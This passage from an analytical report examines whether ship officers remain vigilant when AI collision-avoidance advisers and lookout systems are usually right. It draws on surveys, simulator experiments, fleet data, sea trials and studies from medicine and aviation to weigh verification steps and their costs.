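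Respondents also tended to disagree with the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do", again with a median of 2. Jirak and colleagues take this to mean that people were unlikely to change their decision because of the assistant. But most respondents had already given roughly the expected answer before the assistant recommended the same thing, so they had nothing to change. Someone who would follow any advice and someone who would ignore all of it could both have given this answer. Slightly more respondents agreed with the statement after the crowded scenario, which may mean that people rely on an assistant more when they are unsure, but the shift was small.

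The written comments are more informative. Respondents saw the assistant as helpful for understanding traffic and saving time, but many of their worries concerned over-reliance. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself". Another expected that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves. Others pointed out that faulty sensors or false satellite signals could make the advice wrong, as happens in the crossing encounter.

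Some of the respondents' hopes and fears overlapped. One respondent expected the assistant to give young officers confidence that they were making the safest decision. If the advice is wrong, that confidence is dangerous, especially in an officer who has not yet learned to judge a crossing without help.

The ECDIS study gives some support to the fear of losing skills. Its investigators concluded from interviews and observation that officers' paper-chart navigation skills were eroding, which made the officers less effective as a backup when the automation failed. They did not test anyone's skills. Collision avoidance might also be different, because officers who compare each recommendation with their own judgement get practice that they would not get from only watching a plotted position.

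A hundred people left the survey before the end, most of them within ten minutes. Jirak and colleagues suspect that still pictures failed to hold their attention. Those who stayed may have been more interested in technology than seafarers in general are. The survey found no clear differences in trust by age or experience, but some groups had only five or ten people, too few to rule out such differences.

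### Trust while a ship avoids a collision

In the Antwerp survey, people rated their trust after each scenario. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, studied how trust changed during a single manoeuvre. They showed 26 seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots, simulated encounters in which an autonomous bulk carrier met a container ship crossing from starboard. The participants could only watch, while an experienced operator secretly steered the "autonomous" ship according to a script.

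The ship turned to starboard at the usual time in one run and to port in another. In two more, it turned to starboard either early or at the last feasible moment. It avoided the other ship every time. After each run, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the ship at five stages, from the start of the voyage to the end of the encounter.

Trust was steady during ordinary navigation, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. These changes were small compared with the differences between people. The five average ratings ranged from 3.62 to 3.94, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants gave the ratings from memory after they knew what the ship had done, so someone who had just watched it turn to port might have remembered trusting it less from the start.

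There is firmer evidence that participants trusted the ship less when it turned to port than when it turned to starboard. Turning to port went against normal practice for a ship in its position, though it still passed safely. Song and colleagues also conclude that acting too early or too late reduced trust, but the only statistically significant difference they report between manoeuvres is between port and starboard.

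Seafarers therefore seem to notice when an autonomous ship does something irregular, which is encouraging. However, the ship manoeuvred in every run, whereas in the encounter with the false AIS position, the wrong advice is to hold course. If trust falls because a manoeuvre makes people pay attention, advice to hold course might not reduce it.

Song and colleagues associate lower trust with more frequent manual checks. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because participants had no checks to make and no controls to use. The study would be more useful for understanding verification if participants could have consulted the radar and taken over, and the researchers had recorded when they did.

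### What officers say they would do

Another statement in the Antwerp survey was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." An officer who agrees is predicting what he or she would do on a future watch, and may be sincere but still wrong.

The prediction also assumes that the officer has formed their own view and noticed that the assistant disagrees, which a complacent officer has not done. In the crossing encounter, the officer who reads "hold course" and goes back to the paperwork never has a differing view to act on, and so could behave as predicted on every watch and still follow the wrong advice.

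People also tend to see complacency as other people's problem. In the comments that Jirak and colleagues quote, the people at risk are "the OOW" and "junior officers", and the navigators who tried Wärtsilä's adviser in a simulator worried about less careful colleagues. Similarly, the complaint about staring at the ECDIS came mainly from masters, managers and pilots. They may be right about the others, but officers who don't see themselves as prone to complacency have less reason to guard against it. The quotations are a selection, so this pattern is tentative and worth testing.

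Crews' own accounts are still worth collecting. In the ECDIS interviews, officers explained why they disabled alarms, which an observer could not have learned by watching. Interviews are probably most reliable when people admit to something unflattering or explain an obstacle, and least reliable when they predict that they will behave well.

### What a field study would need to record

To measure verification aboard working ships, researchers would have to record the advice, the officer's checks and the true traffic situation together.

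| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including "hold course", and the data behind it | Shows each occasion for a check, including those the officer ignored |
| What the officer consulted before acting, and when | Separates a comparison with radar or compass from a second look at the same data |
| What the officer intended before seeing the advice | Separates agreement from persuasion |
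| Other ships' positions from a separate source | Identifies wrong advice, even when it did no harm |
| Traffic, other tasks and time since the system was installed | Helps to tell complacency from a sensible division of attention |

It is hard to record what an officer intended to do before seeing the AI's recommendation. Asking before every recommendation would make the officer assess the traffic first, which is itself a safeguard and would change the behaviour under study. Researchers could instead ask in a small random sample of encounters.

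Eye-tracking glasses would help with the second item. But people can look at something without taking it in, so researchers would need to match glances with other signs of a check, such as selecting the ship on the radar, taking a bearing or mentioning the ship to the lookout.

Wrong advice would be rare. At the rate assumed earlier, 20 recommendations a day with one error in 1,000, researchers would need 2,500 days of ship operation to collect 50 errors. With 31 ships, as many as in the ECDIS study, that would take about 81 days. Even then, if officers caught half of the errors, the margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points either way. Planting false advice would be quicker, but masters who will not disconnect a GPS for a drill would probably, and rightly, refuse to allow it in real traffic.

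The same 2,500 days would produce about 50,000 recommendations, nearly all of them correct. That would be enough to measure how often officers check the advice, because checking can be measured even when the advice is correct. If researchers started on the day a ship received its adviser and followed the same officers for several months, they could see whether checking declined as the run of correct advice grew longer. They would also have to keep the recordings from the company, because officers who expect their employer to watch will check more carefully than usual.

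## Fleet data from AI lookout systems

Unlike the simulator studies and surveys, fleet data come from many ships using a system daily in real traffic. Orca AI, which makes an AI lookout system, and NorthStandard, which insures shipowners against liability claims, analysed data from 139 ships over more than 10.8 million nautical miles. According to MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026), high-severity close encounters fell by 52% between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12.

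The ships may well have become safer. But the study counted close encounters, so it cannot show whether officers would still notice when the system is wrong.

### Where encounters fell

Encounters were classed as high-severity based on the closest point of approach, the time left until it, how the COLREGs applied and traffic density. Encounters had fallen by 22% within six months, so more than half of the improvement came later. Older and newer ships improved by similar amounts.

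Encounters fell by 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and by 18% in the China Sea and Japan Sea, compared with 52% overall. If the regional and overall figures cover the same periods, encounters elsewhere must have fallen by more than 52%. For example, if these regions accounted for half of the early encounters and fell by 27% on average, encounters in other waters would have fallen by 77%.

Crews used the system more in congested waters, which the study treats as a sign of more proactive behaviour, but encounters fell less than average there. The system may still have helped, since ships have less room to keep apart in heavy traffic. However, the figures are not evidence that heavier use led to a larger fall in encounters.

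MarineLink also does not explain what counted as use. Higher use could mean that officers opened the camera view to check radar echoes, or that they watched the screen instead of looking out of the window.

### What else could explain the fall

Because the baseline began after installation, the study does not compare ships with and without the system. If the system helped from the first day, the 52% figure understates its benefit. If the new screen distracted crews at first, or technicians were still adjusting it, the early months were unusually bad and the 52% overstates the benefit. Archived AIS tracks could provide a baseline from before installation, at least for passing distances.

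MarineLink mentions no control ships and no adjustment for changes of route. Suppose a fleet has eight close encounters per 10,000 miles in congested waters and one per 10,000 miles in open waters. If the share of its miles sailed in congested waters drops from 50% to 25%, its overall rate falls by 39%, even though neither type of water has become safer.

The two periods also fall in different seasons. For a ship that received the system in January, the study compares January–March with October–December. Seasonal differences would largely cancel out if installation dates were spread evenly over the year, or if the study compared months 1–3 with months 13–15.

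Coaching is another possible cause. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, Torsten Pedersen describes introducing Orca AI's system on 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan. His team analysed how captains manoeuvred on arrival and departure, gave them feedback and recognised the best performers. He reports that safety improved immediately. The article does not say whether Seaspan's ships were among the 139, but other companies could have coached their captains in the same way. Such coaching is a benefit of the data, though a company might get much of that benefit from recordings alone, without showing officers any advice.

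It is also unclear how the 139 ships were selected for the study. SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026) quotes Orca AI's co-founder Dor Raviv saying more than 1,200 vessels use the system. Many may have had it for less than a year, which would be a legitimate reason to leave them out. If the study also left out ships whose crews had stopped using the system, the remaining ships would look better than the fleet as a whole.

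Orca AI has a commercial interest in a large fall. NorthStandard's interests are mixed. It pays claims when ships collide, so it would lose money by promoting a system that made collisions more likely, but it may also want to show its members that its safety work succeeds. These interests are a good reason to want the thresholds, the raw counts and an independent analysis, though they don't make the result wrong.

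NorthStandard's claims records could help, but collisions are rare. If one ship in 100 had a collision claim each year, 139 ships would have only one or two claims a year, too few to show whether the system had halved the rate. Researchers therefore count close encounters instead. A company with 100 ships to equip could run a better test by installing the system in random order and comparing the ships that have it with those that don't have it yet.

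### How checking can decline while encounters fall

The figures below are invented, but they produce the same 52% fall as in the study. Suppose ships meet 1,000 dangerous situations in each three-month period, and the system warns of 990 and misses ten.

| | Months 1 to 3 | Months 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Close encounters after a correct warning (of 990) | 20 | 5 |
| Close encounters after the system missed the danger (of 10) | 1 | 5 |
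| Total | 21 | 10 |

Crews become better at acting on warnings, so close encounters after a warning fall from 20 to five. But they also rely on the system to find danger. Of the ten dangers it misses, they catch nine at first and only five by the end of the year. The total number of close encounters still falls, because the system is usually right.

The same total of ten could consist of nine close encounters after correct warnings and one after a missed danger. In that case the officers would be checking as well as before. The study's headline figure would be the same for both fleets.

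On these figures, the company would be right to keep the system even though its officers had become complacent. But their complacency could do more harm if the system became less reliable. If false satellite signals or a faulty software update made it miss 100 of the 1,000 dangers, officers who caught only half of those 100 would have about 55 close encounters in total. Officers who still caught nine in ten of them, and handled warnings no better than in the first months, would have about 28.

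The count could also miss some of the failures that matter most. In the crossing encounter with the false AIS position, the software predicts a passing distance of 1.1 miles. If it used the same position to rate the encounter's severity, it would record a safe pass even if the ships missed each other by 50 metres. A system with cameras might detect the discrepancy, but only if the software compares the camera data with the AIS position.

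In The Maritime Executive's article, Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says that the human in the loop "is always going to be there". That may be true, but an officer can be on the bridge without checking the system's advice.

### How often the system itself is wrong

The classification society Lloyd's Register put an assessor on a container ship for a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register assesses AI navigation technology in live vessel trial* (2026) reports that the assessment covered 828 nautical miles, 98 observations and 739 relevant targets, and that the AI system had a precision of 94% and a recall of 98.6%. These figures give some idea of how many errors officers have to catch.

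Precision is the share of a system's detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. The German maritime agency BSH's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* illustrates the difference with a picture of four boats. The software correctly marks two of them and makes one false detection, so its precision is two out of three and its recall is two out of four.

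The trial's percentages imply that false detections were four or five times as common as missed ones. In the drone experiment, that kind of imbalance made people more willing to rely on the aid when it gave no alert.

However, the published numbers are inconsistent. Orca AI gives 635 correct detections out of the 739 targets (86%), which would leave 104 missed. Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea* puts the missed detections at 1.4%, or about ten of the 739. The 1.4% calculation may have left out some of the 739, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

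The method probably also favoured the system, because the assessors used its own screen and recordings, along with radar, AIS and what people could see, to decide what was really there. If only the system could detect an object, finding it would count as a success, but missing it would not count as a failure because nobody would know the object was there.

The assessors recorded traffic about every 30 minutes in open water and every five minutes in heavy traffic, so they could have counted the same ship several times. The 739 targets are weaker evidence than 739 separate ships would be. The percentages do not show how early the system first detected each object, which matters when the officer needs time to check and act.

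The trial still found a benefit. At night, the thermal camera picked up a small, unlit wooden boat that had drifted from its mooring. The officer of the watch first learned of the boat from the system, changed course and reported it to the authorities. Several other small craft produced no meaningful radar echo, so an officer who dismissed every detection that the radar did not confirm would have wrongly dismissed them.

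Lloyd's Register also ran workshops on collecting feedback from crews. Its human factors lead, Stephanie McLay, says in Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* that "how effectively it supports the human operator" also matters. Usability feedback can show whether officers like and understand the display, but not whether they would notice a boat missing from it.

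### The alarms already on the bridge

An AI lookout system adds warnings to bridges that may already have too many. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a Lloyd's Register study, Schliemann-Haug (2024) reports that observers counted bridge alarms by hand on two modern passenger ships of the same design. One ship, which used the company's alarm settings, had 352 alarms in about 16 hours between Minorca and Mallorca. The other, which used more relaxed settings that its captain had ordered, had 105 on a voyage of similar length in the Canary Islands.

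| Average bridge alarms per hour | Three passenger ships, 2004 study | Ship on company settings | Ship on captain's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 3.2 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Coastal waters | 10.8 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Confined waters | 26.2 | 41.6 | 14.2 |

Schliemann-Haug averages the two newer ships and concludes that alarm rates are higher than 20 years ago. But except in the open sea, the ship using the captain's settings had about as many alarms as the older ships or fewer. The settings may matter more than the ship's age, although the first ship also had a longer harbour entrance and slightly more traffic.

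On a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, the first ship had 163 alarms in two hours and 41 minutes. The officers guessed 50 to 70. They navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, while a quartermaster (a crew member serving as lookout) went round muting the alarms. A log of how they handled alarms would have made this watch look much worse than it was, because it would have shown them ignoring the automation without showing that they were keeping a lookout.

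Ignoring alarms is a reasonable habit if few of them matter. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a 2025 conference paper by Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, reports that bridge officers said about a quarter of their most typical alarms required action. They said they read about a third and quickly forgot them. The captain of a very large cruise ship wrote to the researchers that the bridge averaged 196 audible navigation alarms a day. On arrivals, a warning about leaving the route corridor could sound every 10 or 15 seconds, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain feared that the crew would miss an important alarm.

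Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on a much larger dataset, with more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. These alarms came from machinery systems, so they provide little evidence of how officers respond to navigation warnings. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that a pilot project on a cruise ship cut alarms by almost half over six months, mainly by correcting valves, replacing faulty sensors and tuning equipment. A similar remedy on the bridge would be to remove the causes of false warnings before asking officers to take each warning more seriously.

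### Logs that would reveal a decline in checking

The companies that run AI lookout systems could use records from ordinary voyages to test for complacency. They could measure how long officers take to accept advice, but an officer who accepts it quickly may be more skilled, may be checking less, or may have checked the other ship before the advice appeared. Cases where the system and another source disagree are the most informative.

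| What to compare over the year | If officers are still checking | If checking is declining |
|---|---|---|
| Time from advice to acceptance | It falls when the sources agree but stays longer when they disagree | It falls by as much when they disagree |
| Response to a false detection | Officers examine the object, then dismiss it | They dismiss it unexamined or change course needlessly |
| Response to a missed ship | They act about as early as for ships the system detects | They act later, or only when the ship is close |

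Very quick responses can also be hard to interpret. On the Minorca voyage, observers could not tell whether 50 of the alarms came from the radar or from ECDIS, partly because officers acknowledged them so quickly. A log would record 50 prompt responses, but not whether anyone had read the messages.

Ships that the AI lookout misses are the most valuable cases and the hardest to find, because the system has no record of detecting them. Reviewers would need to compare the system's log with stored radar data and go through the video. The MASS Code's logging provisions would preserve some of this data, but only on ships the code covers.

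A fleet the size of Orca AI's could supply enough cases. If each of 139 ships met 20 others a day and the system missed one in 1,000, it would miss about 250 ships every three months. If officers acted in time on 90% of these in the first three months and 75% in the last three, the difference would be far too large to put down to chance.

The analysis would have to follow individual officers as well as ships, because crews change during a year. If officers checked less the longer they served on board, but newcomers who checked more kept replacing those who left, the ship's average could stay the same.

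## Which verification steps catch wrong advice

Officers are probably more likely to catch wrong advice if they form their own judgement before seeing it and then check the advice against information the system did not use. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, law, aviation and process control, because none of the bridge studies cited here compared one verification step with another. But people who judge first may reject more good advice, and checking the radar or compass properly can take more time than officers have in traffic.

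### Pressing "accept" or reading an explanation

Confirming advice with a button requires the least effort from the officer. Officials in Catalonia use a button to confirm or modify ratings from RisCanvi, software that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This does not prove that officials confirm without thinking, because the figures do not show how often they should have disagreed.

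An experiment with radiologists is more informative because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could have rejected the wrong suggestions by examining the mammogram in front of them. An officer who reads "hold course" and then glances at the radar is in a similar position.

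Explanations may not reliably help people catch wrong advice. They helped modestly in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, where people could check the reasoning against facts on the same screen. However, in *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined 16 versions of explained advice from earlier studies and found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

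### Judging first and seeing the advice second

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI that rated the probability of guilt as high or low. In the last case, the AI's rating contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

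The people who had judged first made better judgements, but many abandoned them after seeing the wrong rating, which they could confirm or modify. Only 43% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the rating from the start.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, and 32 chose "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong. On a ship's bridge, such doubt could be enough to prevent a collision, because Rule 7 requires an officer in doubt to assume there is a risk. A company could have officers record whether they see a risk before the advice appears, and treat the risk as real if either the officer or the system identifies one.

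Judging before seeing the advice can make people less accurate when the advice is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others saw them only after making their own diagnosis. On the findings where experts were expected to disagree least, those who judged first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's findings, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. An officer equally reluctant to change a judgement might dismiss a correct warning about an unlit boat.

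In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians also did no better when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's opinion. They scored 82% this way and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had good reason to follow it. The trial gives a reason not to adopt judging first as a general rule, but it provides little evidence on how to catch a rare error.

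The extra step need not add time. The veterinary radiologists who judged first spent a median of 139 seconds on each image, compared with 152 seconds for the others. But they tended to feel that the AI slowed them down, and they found it useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in a Harvard experiment disliked similar measures, and that those who benefited most were already inclined to think things through. A researcher quoted in the article expects professionals in high-stakes work to accept such steps more readily. That is plausible for ships' officers, but a tired officer may still tick "no risk" just to reach the advice.

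Another approach is to help people assess the situation themselves before any advice arrives. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 airline pilots in a simulated flight whose destination airport had closed. The software did not take into account that heavy traffic was using up capacity at Hanover, one possible alternative.

| Support from the software | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
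|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations, including Hanover | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about nearby airports, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group without AI. Three pilots in that group first set the recommendations aside to think for themselves, and two of them remembered the traffic. The continuous hints look promising, but their benefit is uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. The hints could also mislead pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they thought the runway was fine.

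### Comparing the advice with another source

The closest tests of this step come from simulated process control. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a spacecraft's life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could click to see the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 77 of the 88 rejected it. The researchers tracked two groups' checking over the whole session, and students in those groups had opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on earlier faults.

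*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a similar experiment with much less checking and many more errors. The 23 participants opened about 60% of the necessary readings, and 74% followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the readings on earlier faults, while the others had opened 49%. More careful people may also be better at diagnosing faults, so the extra checking may not explain the whole difference.

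Of the 11 students in the spacecraft experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed to refute it. Four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. Bridge officers might make this mistake less often if procedure required them to say or write down a result, such as "echo 5.7 miles, AIS 6.8", instead of just looking at the radar. None of the studies cited here tested that.

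The source an officer checks against matters as much as the care taken in checking. Suppose an adviser that works from AIS gives 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong, nine because another ship broadcast a false position and one because of a software fault. An officer who recalculates every passing distance from the AIS data without error will find the software fault but accept the other nine wrong recommendations, which rest on the same false data. This check lowers the chance that an accepted recommendation is wrong only from 1% to 0.9%. If the officer instead compares each AIS symbol with its radar echo and spots 90% of the false positions, about two errors remain, and the chance falls to 0.2%.

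Recalculating from AIS could even do harm if it made the officer more confident. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes a similar point about eye photographs, where further human review can correct an AI's error only if the readers do not make the same error.

Every source on the bridge is vulnerable to some fault. Radar can miss a small wooden boat. A faulty gyrocompass can give wrong bearings, and a drift of 1 degree a minute, as in the later Newcastle exercise, would shift a steady bearing by 6 degrees in six minutes. A ship on a collision course could then seem to be passing clear. The echo sounder gives no information about other ships, but it measures the depth of water under the ship, so it can show that the ship is not where the chart display places it, unless the seabed is flat.

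### A second person's agreement

Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the scheme using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The scheme was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

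However, the scheme was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the scheme's accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than that of people with AI advice, and 17 points lower than that of people with no AI. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person usually agreed with it.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | First person, after seeing the advice | Second person, without seeing it |
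|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The second person probably did poorly on the AI's errors because those cases were hard for people too. The ship with the false AIS position is different, since anyone who takes two bearings can see the danger. A second officer with a compass might therefore do much better than 47%. An officer who only looks at the adviser's screen might do worse, because Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

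A second person may be more likely to catch wrong advice if they think it came from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first opinions from either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This suggests that an officer who calls the master should say "the software predicts a safe pass", because "she'll pass clear" sounds like the officer's own judgement. The evidence is thin, though, and final accuracy was still lower when the AI gave the first opinion.

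The closest tests with seafarers leave large gaps.

| Step | Closest test with seafarers cited here | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Press "accept" | None | – |
| Read an explanation | Van de Merwe's experiment with navigators | Known wrong advice |
| Judge first | The Antwerp online survey | Wrong advice and a working bridge |
| Check another source | The Newcastle compass exercises | Manoeuvre advice and an instruction to compare sources |
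| Obtain a second person's agreement | None | – |

### Practising on deliberate failures

A company can also train officers with an adviser that sometimes fails. Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of their students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then let the aid work correctly until it failed at the end. Two of the 44 students who saw the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who did not. The researchers had warned everyone to cross-check every diagnosis, so experiencing a failure seems to have helped beyond the warning.

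It is less clear how long this protection lasts. When a wrong diagnosis came after five correct ones, none of the 22 students who had seen a failure followed it, compared with six of the 22 who had not. When it came after 20 correct ones, over about two hours, two students who had seen a failure followed it, as did three who had not. The groups are too small to show that the protection fades, but the results give little assurance that it would last through a six-month contract at sea.

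Training also seems to work only for the kind of failure that people practise. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their participants with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and only told the others that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of those who had only been told also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The difference had almost disappeared by the aid's next miss, presumably because the others had learned from the first one.

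Yet training on missed faults did not change how many participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same group, practising with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not make them look harder for faults that the aid had failed to report.

Officers would therefore need to practise with ships the system misses and, separately, with wrong advice about ships it has detected. Both exercises could reduce automation bias, but neither would completely prevent it, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training. None of the bridge studies cited here tested such training. The Newcastle group's video explained complacency but did not let people experience an adviser failing.

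### When a check pays

A check that catches wrong advice can still do more harm than good if it leads officers to reject too much good advice. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. If an officer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 1% of the 990 good ones, the officer stops five errors but also rejects about ten good recommendations.

Let *H* be the average harm from following a wrong recommendation, *h* the average harm from rejecting a good one, and *c* the cost of one check. Compared with following every recommendation, checking pays when:

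5*H* > 10*h* + 1,000*c*, or *H* > 2*h* + 200*c*

If a needless change of course costs $100 in fuel and delay and a check costs $1 of the officer's time, checking saves money only if *H* is more than $400. Most wrong recommendations do no damage, so this average depends on how often one leads to an accident. The *Royal Majesty* grounding cost about $7 million. If an accident costs that much, checking saves money when more than one wrong recommendation in 17,500 would otherwise lead to one.

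Each check is less valuable when the system is more reliable. If the system gave one wrong recommendation in 1,000 instead of ten, *H* would have to be more than $4,000 for checking to pay, and more than one wrong recommendation in 1,750 would have to lead to such an accident. This is a good reason to concentrate checks on close encounters, provided that the officer does not rely on the system's own output to identify them.

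Whether a check helps also depends on what the officer does after rejecting advice. Turning away when the system correctly recommended holding course usually delays the ship by a few minutes. Holding course when it correctly recommended a turn could cause a collision. In that case *h* could be as large as *H*, and a check that led officers to reject ten good recommendations along with five bad ones would do more harm than good. Officers should therefore need stronger evidence to dismiss a warning than to dismiss advice that no action is needed.

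The next table uses the same method to compare different arrangements. It assumes that an officer working alone judges 90% of encounters correctly, whether or not the system is right. It uses the rates at which people accepted or rejected the AI's answers in Berger's datasets, and ignores the time each check takes.

| Who decides | Wrong advice stopped (of 10) | Good advice refused (of 990) | *H* must exceed |
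|---|---|---|---|
| Officer always follows own judgement | 9 | 99 | 11*h* |
| Officer judges first, then revises at Berger's rates | 7 | 65 | 9*h* |
| Second person settles disagreements, judging 90% correctly | 8 | 10 | 1.2*h* |
| Second person settles disagreements at Berger's rates | 4 | 29 | 7*h* |

For example, an officer who judges first is initially right on nine of the ten wrong recommendations and keeps that view 80% of the time, so the officer rejects about seven of them. The officer is initially wrong on 99 of the good recommendations and switches to the system's answer on 34% of those, so the officer also rejects about 65 good recommendations.

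A good second person helps mainly by preventing mistaken refusals. The two rows for a second person differ so much because the first rests on the assumption that this person finds the system's errors no harder to spot than other cases. The AI in Berger's datasets was also wrong far more often than one recommendation in 100, so officers with a more accurate system would probably defer to it more often. They would then stop fewer errors and refuse less good advice.

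People may also reject AI advice because they worry about how they look to others. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), this concern made participants follow AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was 85% accurate but replaced some of its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. A company that praises officers for challenging the software could encourage them to reject its advice mainly to impress others.

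### What an officer can do in six minutes

Suppose two ships meet head-on, each at 15 knots, so they close at half a mile a minute. If the system recommends holding course when they are six miles apart, and any turn must start by the time they are three miles apart, the officer has six minutes to check the advice and choose a manoeuvre. The table's times for starting an automatic plot and calling the master are assumptions.

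| Check | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passing distance from a radar plot already running | A few seconds | Nearly 6 minutes |
| Compare the AIS symbol with the radar echo | Up to 1 minute | About 5 minutes |
| Start an automatic radar plot and wait for a steady result | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Call the master from the cabin and explain | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Plot the echo by hand over six minutes | At least 6 minutes | None |
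| Take two compass bearings six minutes apart | 6 minutes | None |

Taking the bearings closer together makes them less useful. If the other ship will pass half a mile to one side, its bearing changes by only 1 degree in the first two minutes, but by nearly 5 degrees over the full six minutes. After two minutes, a 1-degree error in reading the compass could make a half-mile pass look like a collision course, or a collision course look like a safe pass.

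Comparing AIS with radar fits easily into the time available, but it only shows whether the AIS position is right. If the two disagree, the officer still has to find out where the other ship is going, which is quick if the radar was already tracking it before the advice appeared. Officers should start the plot and take the first bearing as soon as they notice a ship, without waiting for a recommendation. That also gives them the evidence to judge for themselves before seeing the advice.

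At one minute per comparison, an officer could check at most six ships and would have no time left to decide about any of them. If both ships in the example were travelling at 20 knots, the officer would have only four and a half minutes. A company could set the system to give advice at nine miles instead of six, which would double the time to 12 minutes at 15 knots, but the officer would then receive more advice about ships that would soon have turned away anyway.

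The officer can act before completing a check. If the radar and AIS disagree at five miles and there is no time to find out why, that doubt is reason enough to act. Requiring two bearings before every change of course could make the ship less safe.

### Machines that watch the officer, conflict drills and fewer alerts

One alternative is to reverse the roles, so that the officer navigates and the machine monitors. A system more capable than today's watch alarm could alert the officer when the radar shows a ship getting close and the officer has not acted. Monitoring suits a machine because boredom does not affect it, even hours into an empty watch.

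MarineLink's *Tech Talk* describes an electronic lookout that the equipment maker ABB is developing. Kalevi Tervo, who manages the company's work on autonomous shipping, expects it to be most useful in good weather on open seas, when little changes and people tend to get tired and bored. He suggests that the bridge could then be left unattended under certain conditions. That goes further than monitoring the officer, because nobody would be there to notice a danger that the electronic lookout had missed.

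A machine that only backs up the officer is easier to justify, because the officer could still see a danger it missed. But officers might come to wait for its alarm, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers relied on theirs. A monitor that used the same false AIS position as the adviser would also give no warning, so it should use radar or cameras instead. Companies should test whether officers keep as good a lookout once the monitor is installed, which none of the studies cited here measured.

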